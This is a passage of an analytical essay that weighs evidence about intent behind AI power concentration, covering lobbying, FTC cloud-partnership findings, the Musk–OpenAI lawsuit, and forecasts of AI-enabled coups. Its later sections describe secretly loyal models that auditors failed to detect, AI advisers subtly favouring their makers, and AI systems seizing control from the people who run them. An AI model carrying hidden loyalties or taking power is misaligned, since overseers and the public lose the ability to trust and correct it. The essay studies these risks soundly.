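A more plausible version of the accusation is that Anthropic wants the law to require what Anthropic already does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks long before SB 53 made them compulsory, so the law requires little new work from them, while a large rival without a framework has to write one. But a company that sincerely thought such frameworks necessary would also have adopted one early and then asked lawmakers to require the same of others. The pattern is about equally likely under either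 explanation, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the wave of state AI regulation is probably false. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 months after it was introduced, and the bill drew on a report by experts whom the governor had asked for advice. American state legislators introduced around a thousand AI bills in 2025, many about subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software. Anthropic may have helped SB 53 pass, and it may have done more in private than in public, but it would have needed an extraordinary lobbying operation to be principally responsible for so many bills on such different subjects.

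OpenAI's record supports the capture theory better. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) recall that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the U.S. Senate in May 2023 for a new agency that would issue a limited number of licences to developers. They do not assume he was sincere, and compare him to the railway tycoons who noticed that laws they helped to write could favour established companies over newcomers. A cap on licences would keep out newcomers far more than SB 53 does.

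Yet by May 2025, Altman was telling senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies could release models. If he had wanted licences to exclude competitors, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when there were more competitors. But the new administration disliked AI regulation, so someone with that motive would have stopped asking for licences he couldn't get. Someone who thought licences were essential to public safety would have been more likely to keep asking, although he could also have changed his mind. The reversal is therefore some evidence that Altman was insincere in 2023, but hardly any that he wanted to exclude rivals.

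When a leading company calls for the whole industry to slow down, its motives are hard to read for a similar reason. Suppose a laboratory is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival. If both stop for six months, it is still twelve months ahead, but if it stops alone, its lead falls to six. Pausing alone is therefore much better evidence that a laboratory fears what it is building than only calling for a general pause. But an accident or the threat of a lawsuit can also make a company stop.

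Sacks might object that this standard of proof is too high, because clever companies don't write down that they are using fear to win favourable laws. That may be true, but a lower standard would also let anyone accuse Sacks of attacking Anthropic to protect venture capitalists' investments in start-ups, and he would presumably want evidence for that accusation.

### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

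In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper written in reply, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Existential risks threaten human extinction or something comparably bad. Some critics go further and say warnings about these risks serve AI companies by drawing attention away from harms such as biased software and lost jobs.

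The word "serve" leaves it unclear whether anyone means to distract the public. Vertesi and colleagues are more careful than most about this. They describe five "decoys", including talk of AI safety, that keep critics busy while investors and AI companies build up wealth and power. They call the result misdirection, "intentional or not", and say that companies construct some decoys on purpose while well-meaning critics create others. This is mainly a claim about effects, although their comparisons with conjurers and hunters, who deceive on purpose, may lead readers to take it as an accusation.

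Researchers can test whether the warnings distract people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

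Reading about catastrophe mostly didn't make people think AI was less capable of causing present harms. In the first study, people rated this capability on a five-point scale, and those who had read about catastrophe gave ratings 0.18 points higher than the control group's. In the third study the difference was 0.12 points, which may have been chance. Every group in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

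One result in the other direction suggested a small distraction effect, but it did not replicate. In the second study, which had 3,000 participants, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for the number of tests, the result fell just short of significance. When they repeated the question with 4,800 new participants, the difference was 0.11 in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

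The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or unemployment. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and they don't measure what legislators, journalists or charities do. Senators have limited time for hearings, so a hearing on extinction might replace one on hiring software even if the senators are no less concerned about hiring. To test that, researchers could count hearings, grants and articles before and after the warnings became prominent. Hoes drew a similarly limited conclusion, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

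The experiments also don't test the main claim of Vertesi and colleagues. They worry that people overlook who owns and finances AI, and they think that even concern about biased algorithms or suicides involving chatbots can divert attention from this. So their claim could hold even if readers of the catastrophe headlines remained worried about bias. A suitable experiment would test whether reading about either kind of risk makes people less interested in monopolies or capital gains tax. As far as it goes, Hoes and Gilardi's finding is stronger evidence against the *Nature* editors' fear than against the decoys paper.

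Very little can count against the theory in the decoys paper. The paper says that support for regulation can help the companies, and so can opposition to it. It says that debates about whether AI works also help them, as do predictions that AI will transform everything, and that critics who consult affected communities lend AI legitimacy. These claims may all be true, but a theory that treats nearly every response as useful to the powerful is close to the neo-elitists' broad definition of a nondecision. The paper partly avoids this problem by naming some policies that it does not regard as decoys, such as stronger antitrust enforcement. If countries where people worry a lot about AI safety also had the strictest antitrust enforcement against AI companies, that should reduce confidence in the theory.

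The evidence on intent is thin, but timing counts against the idea that companies invented the warnings to distract people. Vertesi and colleagues trace the warnings to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom around the turn of the millennium, long before there was an AI industry with a reputation to protect. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But an old and sincere worry can be put to a new use, so the timing is much better evidence of why the warnings began than of why a company's press office repeats them now.

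A warning of extinction isn't an obvious choice either for a company that only wants to change the subject, since it could talk about curing cancer without encouraging anyone to regulate its product. A better cynical explanation is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Vertesi and colleagues say that companies do use the language of safety to stand out to investors. But many academics with no AI company to advertise have signed the same warnings, so at least some people sign because they believe what the warnings say.

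The warnings may not be effective as propaganda either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings are a poor way to frighten the public into supporting new laws, which Sacks thought was their purpose. But a company could mistakenly believe the warnings work, and people often persist with strategies that fail.

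### Computing power and capital

Vertesi and colleagues also write that "tech titans are currently consolidating control over every aspect of the AI supply chain" and that they do it to keep their firms central as AI grows. The rival explanation is that training is so expensive, and chips so scarce, that the industry would have become concentrated even if every company had only tried to build good products.

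The best public evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition agency. It ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents about the partnerships between the cloud companies and the AI developers. The FTC staff's findings appear in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Based on public reports, it puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. Much of the money was to return to the investors as spending on their cloud services. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's and at least $3 billion on Google's, which is more than Google had invested.

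Most of the terms fit both explanations.

| What the FTC staff describe | How costs and scarcity could explain it | How an aim to exclude could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud | The investor reduces its risk and gains a large customer | The developer can't easily move to another cloud |
| Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 | Microsoft wanted a guaranteed user for an expensive supercomputer | Rival clouds lost the chance to serve a leading developer |
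| One developer could not release a model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud | The investor wanted its customers to have the newest model | The developer couldn't use better models to win customers directly |
| Investors received confidential technical and financial information | They needed it to plan data centres and watch their investment | They could use it to build competing models |
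| One provider could not supply chips to many start-ups in 2023 | There were too few chips | Its partner's rivals would fall behind |

The internal documents are more informative, because the companies wrote them for their own use. One provider's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance to sell a large amount of cloud computing. Another provider noted that the risk was small, since it could use the equipment itself or sell the capacity to others if its partner ran out of money. Learning was another motive, and at least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. These are ordinary commercial aims, although the last suggests that the provider expected to compete with the company it was funding.

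At least one provider also wanted to ensure that a major developer did not train its models only on a competitor's chips. This is the closest the documents come to showing a plan about market structure, but its likely effect on concentration is mixed. The FTC did not name the competitor. If it was Nvidia, which dominates the chip market, the partnership would have reduced concentration in chips while tying a leading developer more closely to one of the big cloud providers. Someone who accuses the provider of wanting to concentrate "AI" would have to say which part of the industry they mean.

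The documents about the chip shortage are the most useful for separating an aim from a known side effect. In 2023 one provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed many chips for a short time and couldn't commit to long contracts, so it knew that start-ups were going without chips. A provider, possibly the same one, also called it "a problem" that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips at steep discounts, and it complained of hoarding. Executives who wanted the start-ups to fail would be less likely to describe the situation to one another in those terms.

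Some start-ups would have gone without computing power even if the partnerships had not existed. Amazon said in October 2024 that pretty much every company could have sold more AI capacity than it had, and that the main constraint was a lack of chips. The partnerships probably affected which start-ups went without, since companies that could promise billions of dollars over several years got capacity first. They also helped OpenAI and Anthropic reach the frontier. Without Microsoft's money, there might have been fewer leading developers, so the partnerships may have made the market for models less concentrated while making the market for cloud computing more concentrated.

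To find an intention to exclude, investigators would need a case in which costs and scarcity don't explain the refusal. Suppose a cloud company has idle chips, and a start-up offers to pay the same price as the company's partner for the same length of contract. If the company still refuses, it gives up money, and harming a competitor becomes a likely reason. The FTC staff don't report such a case, but they asked only five companies for documents and did not gather evidence from the start-ups, so they were not well placed to find one.

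The commissioners drew different conclusions from the study. In the FTC's announcement, its chair, Lina Khan, said that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the report, but in a statement joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, he told readers to skip its section on possible effects or read it "with tremendous skepticism" (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He had a point, because the staff said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope and that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson still thought AI might be the biggest challenge the large technology companies had faced, and he wanted the FTC to make sure that they did not control AI developers in order to weaken that challenge.

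The deals in which cloud companies hired the leaders of promising start-ups deserve more suspicion. In 2024 the chief executives of Inflection, Character.ai and Adept went to work for Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for its deal. AI Now counts Inflection among the challengers that had seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023. The deals made the industry more concentrated than it would have been if the three companies had flourished independently. But they might not have flourished, since each was competing against companies with far more money. The buyers also had an obvious reason to want the people, whom FTC staff describe as rare. It would help to know whether Microsoft would have paid as much for Inflection's staff if Inflection could have stayed strong without them.

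Later inquiries have found clearer misconduct, but mostly in older markets. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company. A few months later, an inquiry by the same authority concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms for its business software made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete in cloud computing. A US judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its AI assistant, Gemini. The search case shows that Google was willing to pay to keep rivals out of one market, which makes it somewhat more likely that it would do so in another. But the judge included Gemini as a precaution and did not find that Google had already excluded rival assistants.

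Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI has since ended. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal over new capacity in place of exclusivity. It gave up that right in October, in a settlement in which OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI then signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. If Microsoft's main aim had been to keep OpenAI away from other clouds, it would have been reluctant to agree to this, whatever OpenAI offered in return. But it may have had little choice, because OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build. Even without exclusivity, most of the money still goes to a few very large companies.

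A separate accusation concerns capital. In October 2024 newspapers reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later said that investors could back whomever they liked, but that those who took an active stake in a competitor would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information. A company might set that condition purely to protect its secrets. We could test this by looking for an investor who offered to go without the confidential information. If OpenAI still objected to that investor backing a rival, secrecy wasn't the real reason. Musk made the companies' fundraising part of his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that this antitrust claim was still unresolved in May 2026.

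### Who wanted control of OpenAI

The rest of that lawsuit has produced the best available evidence of what the founders of an AI company wanted. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 with Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others, and was one of its main early donors. He left the board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by turning OpenAI into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself proposed a for-profit company, provided that he kept control (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

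Emails that became public through the case suggest a different motive at the beginning, which was fear that someone else would control advanced AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that somebody was almost certainly going to develop it, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did so first. Musk wrote the next year that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him extreme mental stress. A person who only fears a rival's control should be content with an arrangement in which nobody is in charge, while a person who wants control for himself will turn it down.

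The founders came close to running this test in 2017. They had agreed that OpenAI needed far more money than a charity could raise, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he added that this would change quickly as the company grew. In September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can). He argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit.

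This is strong evidence that Musk wanted control of the proposed company. It is less clear that he wanted control for its own sake. He may have believed that OpenAI could beat Google only with one person in charge, and that he was the only founder who could raise the money. People who fear a dangerous rival often conclude that they should take command themselves. His promise that his control would fade is some evidence for this reading, but it would have been stronger evidence if he had offered a date or a binding rule.

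In the same letter, Sutskever told Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and that Altman's stated reasons had changed. This is a colleague's suspicion, not an admission, but Sutskever had watched the negotiation closely. He was also writing to Altman directly, years before anyone sued, so he had less reason to exaggerate than the witnesses had in 2026.

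Brockman's private journals also became evidence. In a 2017 entry, he worried that if they accepted Musk's terms, they would lose both their ability to choose and the economics of the deal, and he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. So he wanted money and didn't want Musk to be in charge, but we can't infer from either wish that he wanted to be in charge himself. A journal is better evidence of motive than a speech, although people also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject.

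A single striking line from such a case is weak evidence, because lawyers on both sides searched thousands of messages for lines like it. If one in 10,000 messages from a decent executive sounds power-hungry out of context, an archive of 20,000 messages has an 86% chance of containing at least one. The argument over Musk's role is much stronger evidence because it lasted for weeks, involved specific demands about shares and board seats, and ended with the founders parting.

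The trial was held in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. As The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains, Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He told the court that he hadn't sued earlier because suspecting that someone might steal your car is different from seeing it stolen. The jurors did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity. The verdict would have been about as likely if Altman and Brockman had schemed for years as if they had acted in good faith, so it is almost no evidence of their motives. Musk said that he would appeal.

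The testimony covered more than the verdict did. According to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, several witnesses, including the former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. The board had dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days. His return shows that he had a great deal of power by then, because the board had the formal authority to remove him but couldn't keep him out. It doesn't show that he was already planning in 2015 to acquire that power. If he was sometimes untruthful, we should give less weight to what he says about his motives, but his untruthfulness wouldn't show what those motives were.

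Musk's later conduct also fits two explanations. In February 2025 a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The bid looks like another attempt to take control, but his lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI's board gave up its plan to convert the company. Leah Libresco Sargeant's test, whether someone would happily switch to getting the good without the bad, seems to favour him, because he offered to protect the charity without owning it. But his company xAI competes with OpenAI and would also have gained if OpenAI had found it harder to raise money. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk could have cleared this up by offering to accept the same restrictions on xAI.

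Even if all the founders had wanted control, that would not explain why OpenAI came to depend on a few very rich investors. SFist notes that, according to OpenAI's evidence, Musk agreed in 2018 that the organisation probably needed major investors and a for-profit arm. The founders fought over who would be in charge, but they agreed that training large models would cost far more than donors would give, so any of them would have had to find the money elsewhere. Their ambitions affected who ended up in control, but they explain much less than the cost of computing does about why OpenAI became a large business dependent on investors.

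The founders' fear of one another may have made the industry less concentrated in one respect. OpenAI's founders started it because they didn't trust Google. Seven people who had held leading positions at OpenAI later formed Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after he fell out with Altman. If the founders had been happy to let someone else have control, there might be two or three fewer companies at the frontier today. Someone who wants power can add a competitor to a market as easily as remove one, so proof that a founder wanted control doesn't show whether he made power more concentrated.

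## Forecasts of AI-enabled takeovers and unplanned drift

Ilya Sutskever was making a forecast when he warned Musk in 2017 that the proposed company would let him become a dictator if he chose. The argument behind such forecasts is that certain people would gain from taking power and AI may soon enable them to take it, so some of them may try. Like the benefit inference, this argument starts from a gain, but it treats the gain as a motive for something that may happen later. Accepting it doesn't require believing that the same people caused anything that has already happened.

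The conclusion is also much weaker. Suppose that 20 people will one day be in a position to seize a government with AI, and that each has a 2% chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. That is high enough to justify precautions, although any one of them will almost certainly never try. Someone who accepts the forecast and then announces that a particular chief executive is planning a coup is treating a 2% chance as a certainty. The calculation is correct only if the 20 decide independently. They may not, since a person who hears that a rival is preparing to seize power has a reason to move first.

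A forecast can later turn into an inference that the people who benefited from a trend drove it. If a few companies dominate the world economy in 2040, people who predicted a takeover will say that events proved them right. So will people who predicted that power would drift to those companies without anyone planning it, and the outcome alone may not show which group was right.

### What a forecast has to assume

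People who stand to gain from seizing power can do so only if they also have the capability, the willingness to try, enough helpers who will act together, and opponents too weak to stop them.

A small group's ability to seize power with AI depends on how far AI can replace large organisations. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run. If AI could do that work, a small group could undertake projects of that size without persuading anyone that they were a good idea. But AI may never become that capable, and a group that captured one government would still face all the others.

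Willingness to attempt a takeover depends on what people could lose as well as what they could gain. Most powerful people would do badly if a rival seized all power, so they have an interest in preventing takeovers. They may also fear that an AI system they used to seize power would act against them. But those who try will not be a random sample of powerful people, and a takeover forecast only has to assume that a few will try.

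Recruiting and keeping helpers has traditionally been the hardest part of a takeover. A colonel who joins a coup that fails may be shot, so he wants to know whether the other colonels are joining. After a successful coup, the new ruler still needs generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against him. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI systems could weaken or replace this coalition, and that boards and senior executives could lose their hold over company leaders in the same way.

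Democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, according to 80,000 Hours, and mature democracies almost never have coups. This is encouraging, but plotters in the past had to persuade soldiers, so the record is weaker evidence about a future in which AI might remove that need.

Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions can underestimate the danger, because the conditions may not be independent. If capability, obedient helpers and weak resistance each had a 30% chance and were unrelated, all three would hold only 2.7% of the time. But an automated army that obeyed one person would supply all three at once, so the true figure could be close to 30%. The main remaining condition would then be willingness to attempt a takeover.

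### The 2025 account of AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar forecast in detail how people could deliberately seize power using AI. They start from the fact that people who seize power have needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. They then describe how AI could remove that need.

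Leaders could use AI to take over by deploying systems that are openly loyal to them. A head of state might insist that military AI follow his orders even when they break the law. Soldiers who receive an illegal order can hesitate, leak it or stay in barracks, but an AI system built to obey him would carry it out.

Someone with access to a model's training might also make it secretly loyal to themselves, while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might later install those successors in its ministries and armed forces without knowing about it.

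A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. A few executives or officials might then have the equivalent of millions of expert staff, while their opponents had only older systems.

In all of these cases somebody plans the seizure, but the conditions that allow it can arise without anyone planning them. An army might automate to save lives, and a company might keep its best model in-house to prevent theft. A general who used the automated army to seize power ten years later would be relying on a capability that other people had built for ordinary reasons. So even a successful coup would not show that the plotters had pushed for the automation that made it possible.

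The argument relies on history and on reasoning about systems that don't yet exist. History offers some support, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country, but the plotters still had to persuade the human commanders of the rest of the army not to intervene.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. Because the forecast is conditional, someone who believed it should become less worried if armies and AI companies adopted these measures and the measures worked, even if the potential gains from a coup were just as large.

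### Hadshar's diagram

A deliberate coup is only one way AI could concentrate power. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar draws a diagram with two axes. One runs from humans holding power to AI systems holding it, and the other runs from someone seeking power to power concentrating without a plan. The table gives an illustrative case for each corner of the diagram.

| | Humans end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
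|---|---|---|
| Somebody seeks it | A president who has lost an election stays in office with the help of an automated army | AI systems with aims of their own take control from the people who run them |
| Nobody plans it | Wages collapse, and the owners of AI companies receive most of the world's income | Governments and companies delegate one decision after another until people can't take them back |

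Hadshar regards both axes as matters of degree. For example, a president who follows an AI system's advice on everything falls somewhere between the two columns. She expects most scenarios to involve both power-seeking and drift, and doubts that drawing a strict line between them would help much. She also does not think it is obvious that one end of either axis is worse than the other.

She finds the vertical axis more useful than the distinction between sudden and gradual change. The politicians in her example would take ten years to establish the dictatorship they planned, while competing companies with very persuasive AI could ruin public debate within months without any of them wanting to. Anyone who assumed that slow changes were innocent and fast ones suspicious would misjudge both cases.

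Hadshar qualifies the AI column by noting that people could lose power to a large number of AI systems without that power becoming concentrated. Gradual disempowerment could leave power either concentrated or dispersed.

The 80,000 Hours guide, which Hadshar also wrote, tells a fictional story in which the routes combine. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all the country's AI development under a council, and Apex uses its lead to obtain three of the nine seats. The council relies on advice from Apex's systems, which subtly favour Apex. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and he drops the idea. By 2035 the executives of the two companies have no need to seize control outright, though they could.

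By 2035, Apex had clearly gained. But the government created the council, because it feared China, and Apex deliberately bargained for its seats. The story leaves open how Apex's systems came to favour the company. Elsewhere the guide mentions that AI advisers might favour the companies that built them because those companies trained them to, or because nobody thought carefully about how the training would bias them. If Apex trained its systems to favour it, then it defeated the president on purpose, but if the bias was an oversight, Apex was lucky, at least until an executive noticed the bias and decided to leave it alone.

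In an interview recorded with 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Hadshar said she worries most about such mixtures, in which power grabs, economic forces and damage to people's understanding of events occur together. The worry seems sensible, but the agreement among the four works that describe these mixtures should count as closer to one opinion than to four, because Hadshar co-wrote the account of coups, wrote both the notes and the guide, and commented on a draft of Stead and Hobbs's definition.

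### Whether the definition requires intent

Stead and Hobbs proposed a three-part definition in 2026. AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower most people. The actor or group must use the power to do so. The disempowerment must then become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The formal wording doesn't mention a plan, and people can acquire things without trying to, as heirs do. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure outcomes that an actor favours, and someone can favour an outcome without aiming at it. Several of the routes they describe could also happen without a plan. A laboratory might gradually build up a lead, market structure might give one developer almost all the profit from AI, or a society might come to depend on AI systems because the alternatives have disappeared.

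Their explanation of the definition is stricter. They write that the actor "needs to use the power to disempower a majority of persons", and they describe actors "weaponising" it to entrench themselves. This fits a coup well, but it doesn't easily fit one of their own examples, in which AI displaces workers' incomes on a large scale. A company that sells AI to employers hasn't used its power against the workers in any ordinary sense, even though they lose their wages.

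A loose reading of "use" would be better. If the definition required intent, investigators would have to prove a motive before they could say that extreme concentration had happened. Dahl's advice to define power separately from interests also applies to intent. We can first ask whether a few people hold power that nobody can take back, and then whether anyone planned it.

The definition does require that somebody holds the power. If power passed to thousands of competing AI systems, most people might be just as badly off, but the case would not meet the definition because no small group would be in control. The definition also applies in full only once nobody can reverse the result. By then, knowing who planned it would be of little use, so anyone who wants to prevent such an outcome has to judge earlier, from incomplete evidence.

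### Signs of a plan in progress

People who watch events unfold can test an executive's intent by offering her a new safeguard and seeing whether she accepts it. Historians can't run a similar test on Robert Moses by offering him a taller bridge. However, the executive knows she is being watched, which may change how she responds.

A hidden loyalty in an AI system would be among the most alarming signs of a planned takeover. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Because the definition includes intent, calling a model secretly loyal accuses someone of acting deliberately, and the model's behaviour alone can't justify that accusation.

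In July 2025, for example, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the same research agenda, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its own origins. This is plausible, since a model with information about who owns its developer might treat the owner's opinions as relevant. Users could also see the searches, and anyone who had planted the habit as part of a scheme would probably have hidden it better. But a careless person could have planted it, and xAI would have denied that it was intentional either way.

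Models can also favour some people over others in ways that don't match their makers' interests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the person asking and the person who would lose. The odds that a model refused to help someone take power were 16% lower when the United States was the target than when an American was asking. The difference was in the same direction for American and Chinese models. Anyone who inferred intent from who benefits would have to conclude that American companies trained their models to weaken their own country.

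The experiment shows that a model can consistently favor some people over others for reasons that have little to do with who built it. But it covered only countries, so it doesn't rule out loyalty to a company or a person, and it used models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

To tell a planted loyalty from an accidental one, investigators would need to see the training data, the instructions given to the model and a record of who changed them. Questioning the model may not be enough. In an experiment described in the research agenda, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models narrow secret loyalties. Auditors with realistic access, who could examine only the models' behaviour, failed to distinguish them from ordinary models, and asking the models directly never worked. A clean result from such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a company is innocent.

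Another sign of intent is that somebody removes the checks on their own power but keeps the checks on other people's. Suppose a defence minister has to follow ten rules before using military AI, and four of them require another official to approve his decisions. He abolishes those four, saying this will save time. If he had picked four rules at random, the chance of picking exactly those would be 1 in 210. But he might have picked the slowest rules, and rules that need a second official's approval are often slow. The suspicion would be much stronger if the four were among the quickest to follow.

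Checks can also fail without anyone attacking them. Hadshar mentions that AI might change the world much faster than elections are held, or that companies might become far more capable than the governments that regulate them. She also thinks that losing one check makes it easier to lose the others. When courts, newspapers and legislatures weaken one after another, each failure may have helped cause the next, even if the sequence looks like a campaign. An investigator should find out who proposed each change and whether that person had opposed similar changes when a rival would have benefited.

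People who refuse safeguards that would burden them little also invite suspicion. If a company says it has no wish to control the government, an outside audit for hidden loyalties should be a small burden and would help support that claim. This is a version of Leah Libresco Sargeant's test of whether someone would happily take the good without the bad. Still, a safeguard that looks easy to an outsider may be a heavy burden for the company. An auditor could leak the model to a competitor, and 80,000 Hours accepts that sharing information about AI capabilities without revealing secrets may be technically difficult. The company may also have good reasons to distrust a particular auditor.

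Critics can address these excuses by proposing a different auditor, or an inspection on the company's own premises with nothing taken away. If the company turns down every proposal, and especially if it wants its rivals to submit to the same inspection, the innocent explanations become much less likely. Acceptance proves less, because a company with something to hide would still accept an audit it knew it could pass.

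Haste could produce all these signs together. A laboratory that is afraid of losing a race may keep its capabilities secret, drop slow approval procedures and refuse to spend time on auditors. If each sign is three times as likely when the laboratory is planning a takeover as when it isn't, and the signs are independent, seeing all three has a likelihood ratio of 27. But if haste usually produces them as a set, the second and third add little to the first, and the ratio stays close to 3. Haste would be a less convincing explanation if the laboratory still didn't restore the approvals after the pressure eased, for example after its nearest rival fell a year behind.

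### Blame, punishment and remedies

People usually deserve blame for what they intended or carelessly allowed. An executive who plants a hidden loyalty in a military system does something much worse than one who ignores a warning that the system's training might skew it, but the second may still be negligent. If nobody intended the outcome and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, there may be no one to punish. Dowding calls it the "blame fallacy" to assume that there must be someone.

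American monopoly law draws a similar line. *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966) concerned a maker of fire sprinklers that controlled three alarm companies, which together had 87% of the national market for approved monitoring of buildings from a central station. The U.S. Supreme Court said the government must prove both monopoly power and its "willful acquisition or maintenance", as distinct from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell lost because the companies had divided up markets by agreement, used their prices to hold back competition and bought rivals.

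By this standard, an AI company that came to dominate because it had the best model would have done nothing illegal. But the standard also covers "maintenance", so a company that became dominant by luck can still break the law by what it does to stay dominant.

"Willful" is also less demanding than it sounds. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court looked mainly at the effects of the company's conduct and used evidence of intent only to understand those effects. The standard is stricter when the monopoly doesn't yet exist. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for attempted monopolization only if it behaved anticompetitively, specifically intended to monopolize a market and had a dangerous probability of succeeding. That seems right, because when the harm hasn't happened, there is less evidence beyond what the company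 did and what it was trying to achieve.

Other remedies don't require a finding of intent. Under the Clayton Act, an American court can block a merger that may substantially lessen competition, whatever the companies hoped to gain from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. These measures would hinder a plotter and also slow an unplanned concentration of power, so a government could adopt them without deciding whether anyone was plotting. Hadshar's reluctance to distinguish sharply between power-seeking and drift is therefore reasonable for someone who wants to prevent concentration, though a prosecutor would have to make that distinction.

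Intent still affects which remedies will work. Searching AI systems for hidden loyalties won't help workers whose wages have collapsed because employers no longer need them. Taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the money would help those workers, but it wouldn't stop a general from seizing power with an automated army. Some remedies also move power instead of spreading it. For example, 80,000 Hours says that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

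### Two ways of being wrong

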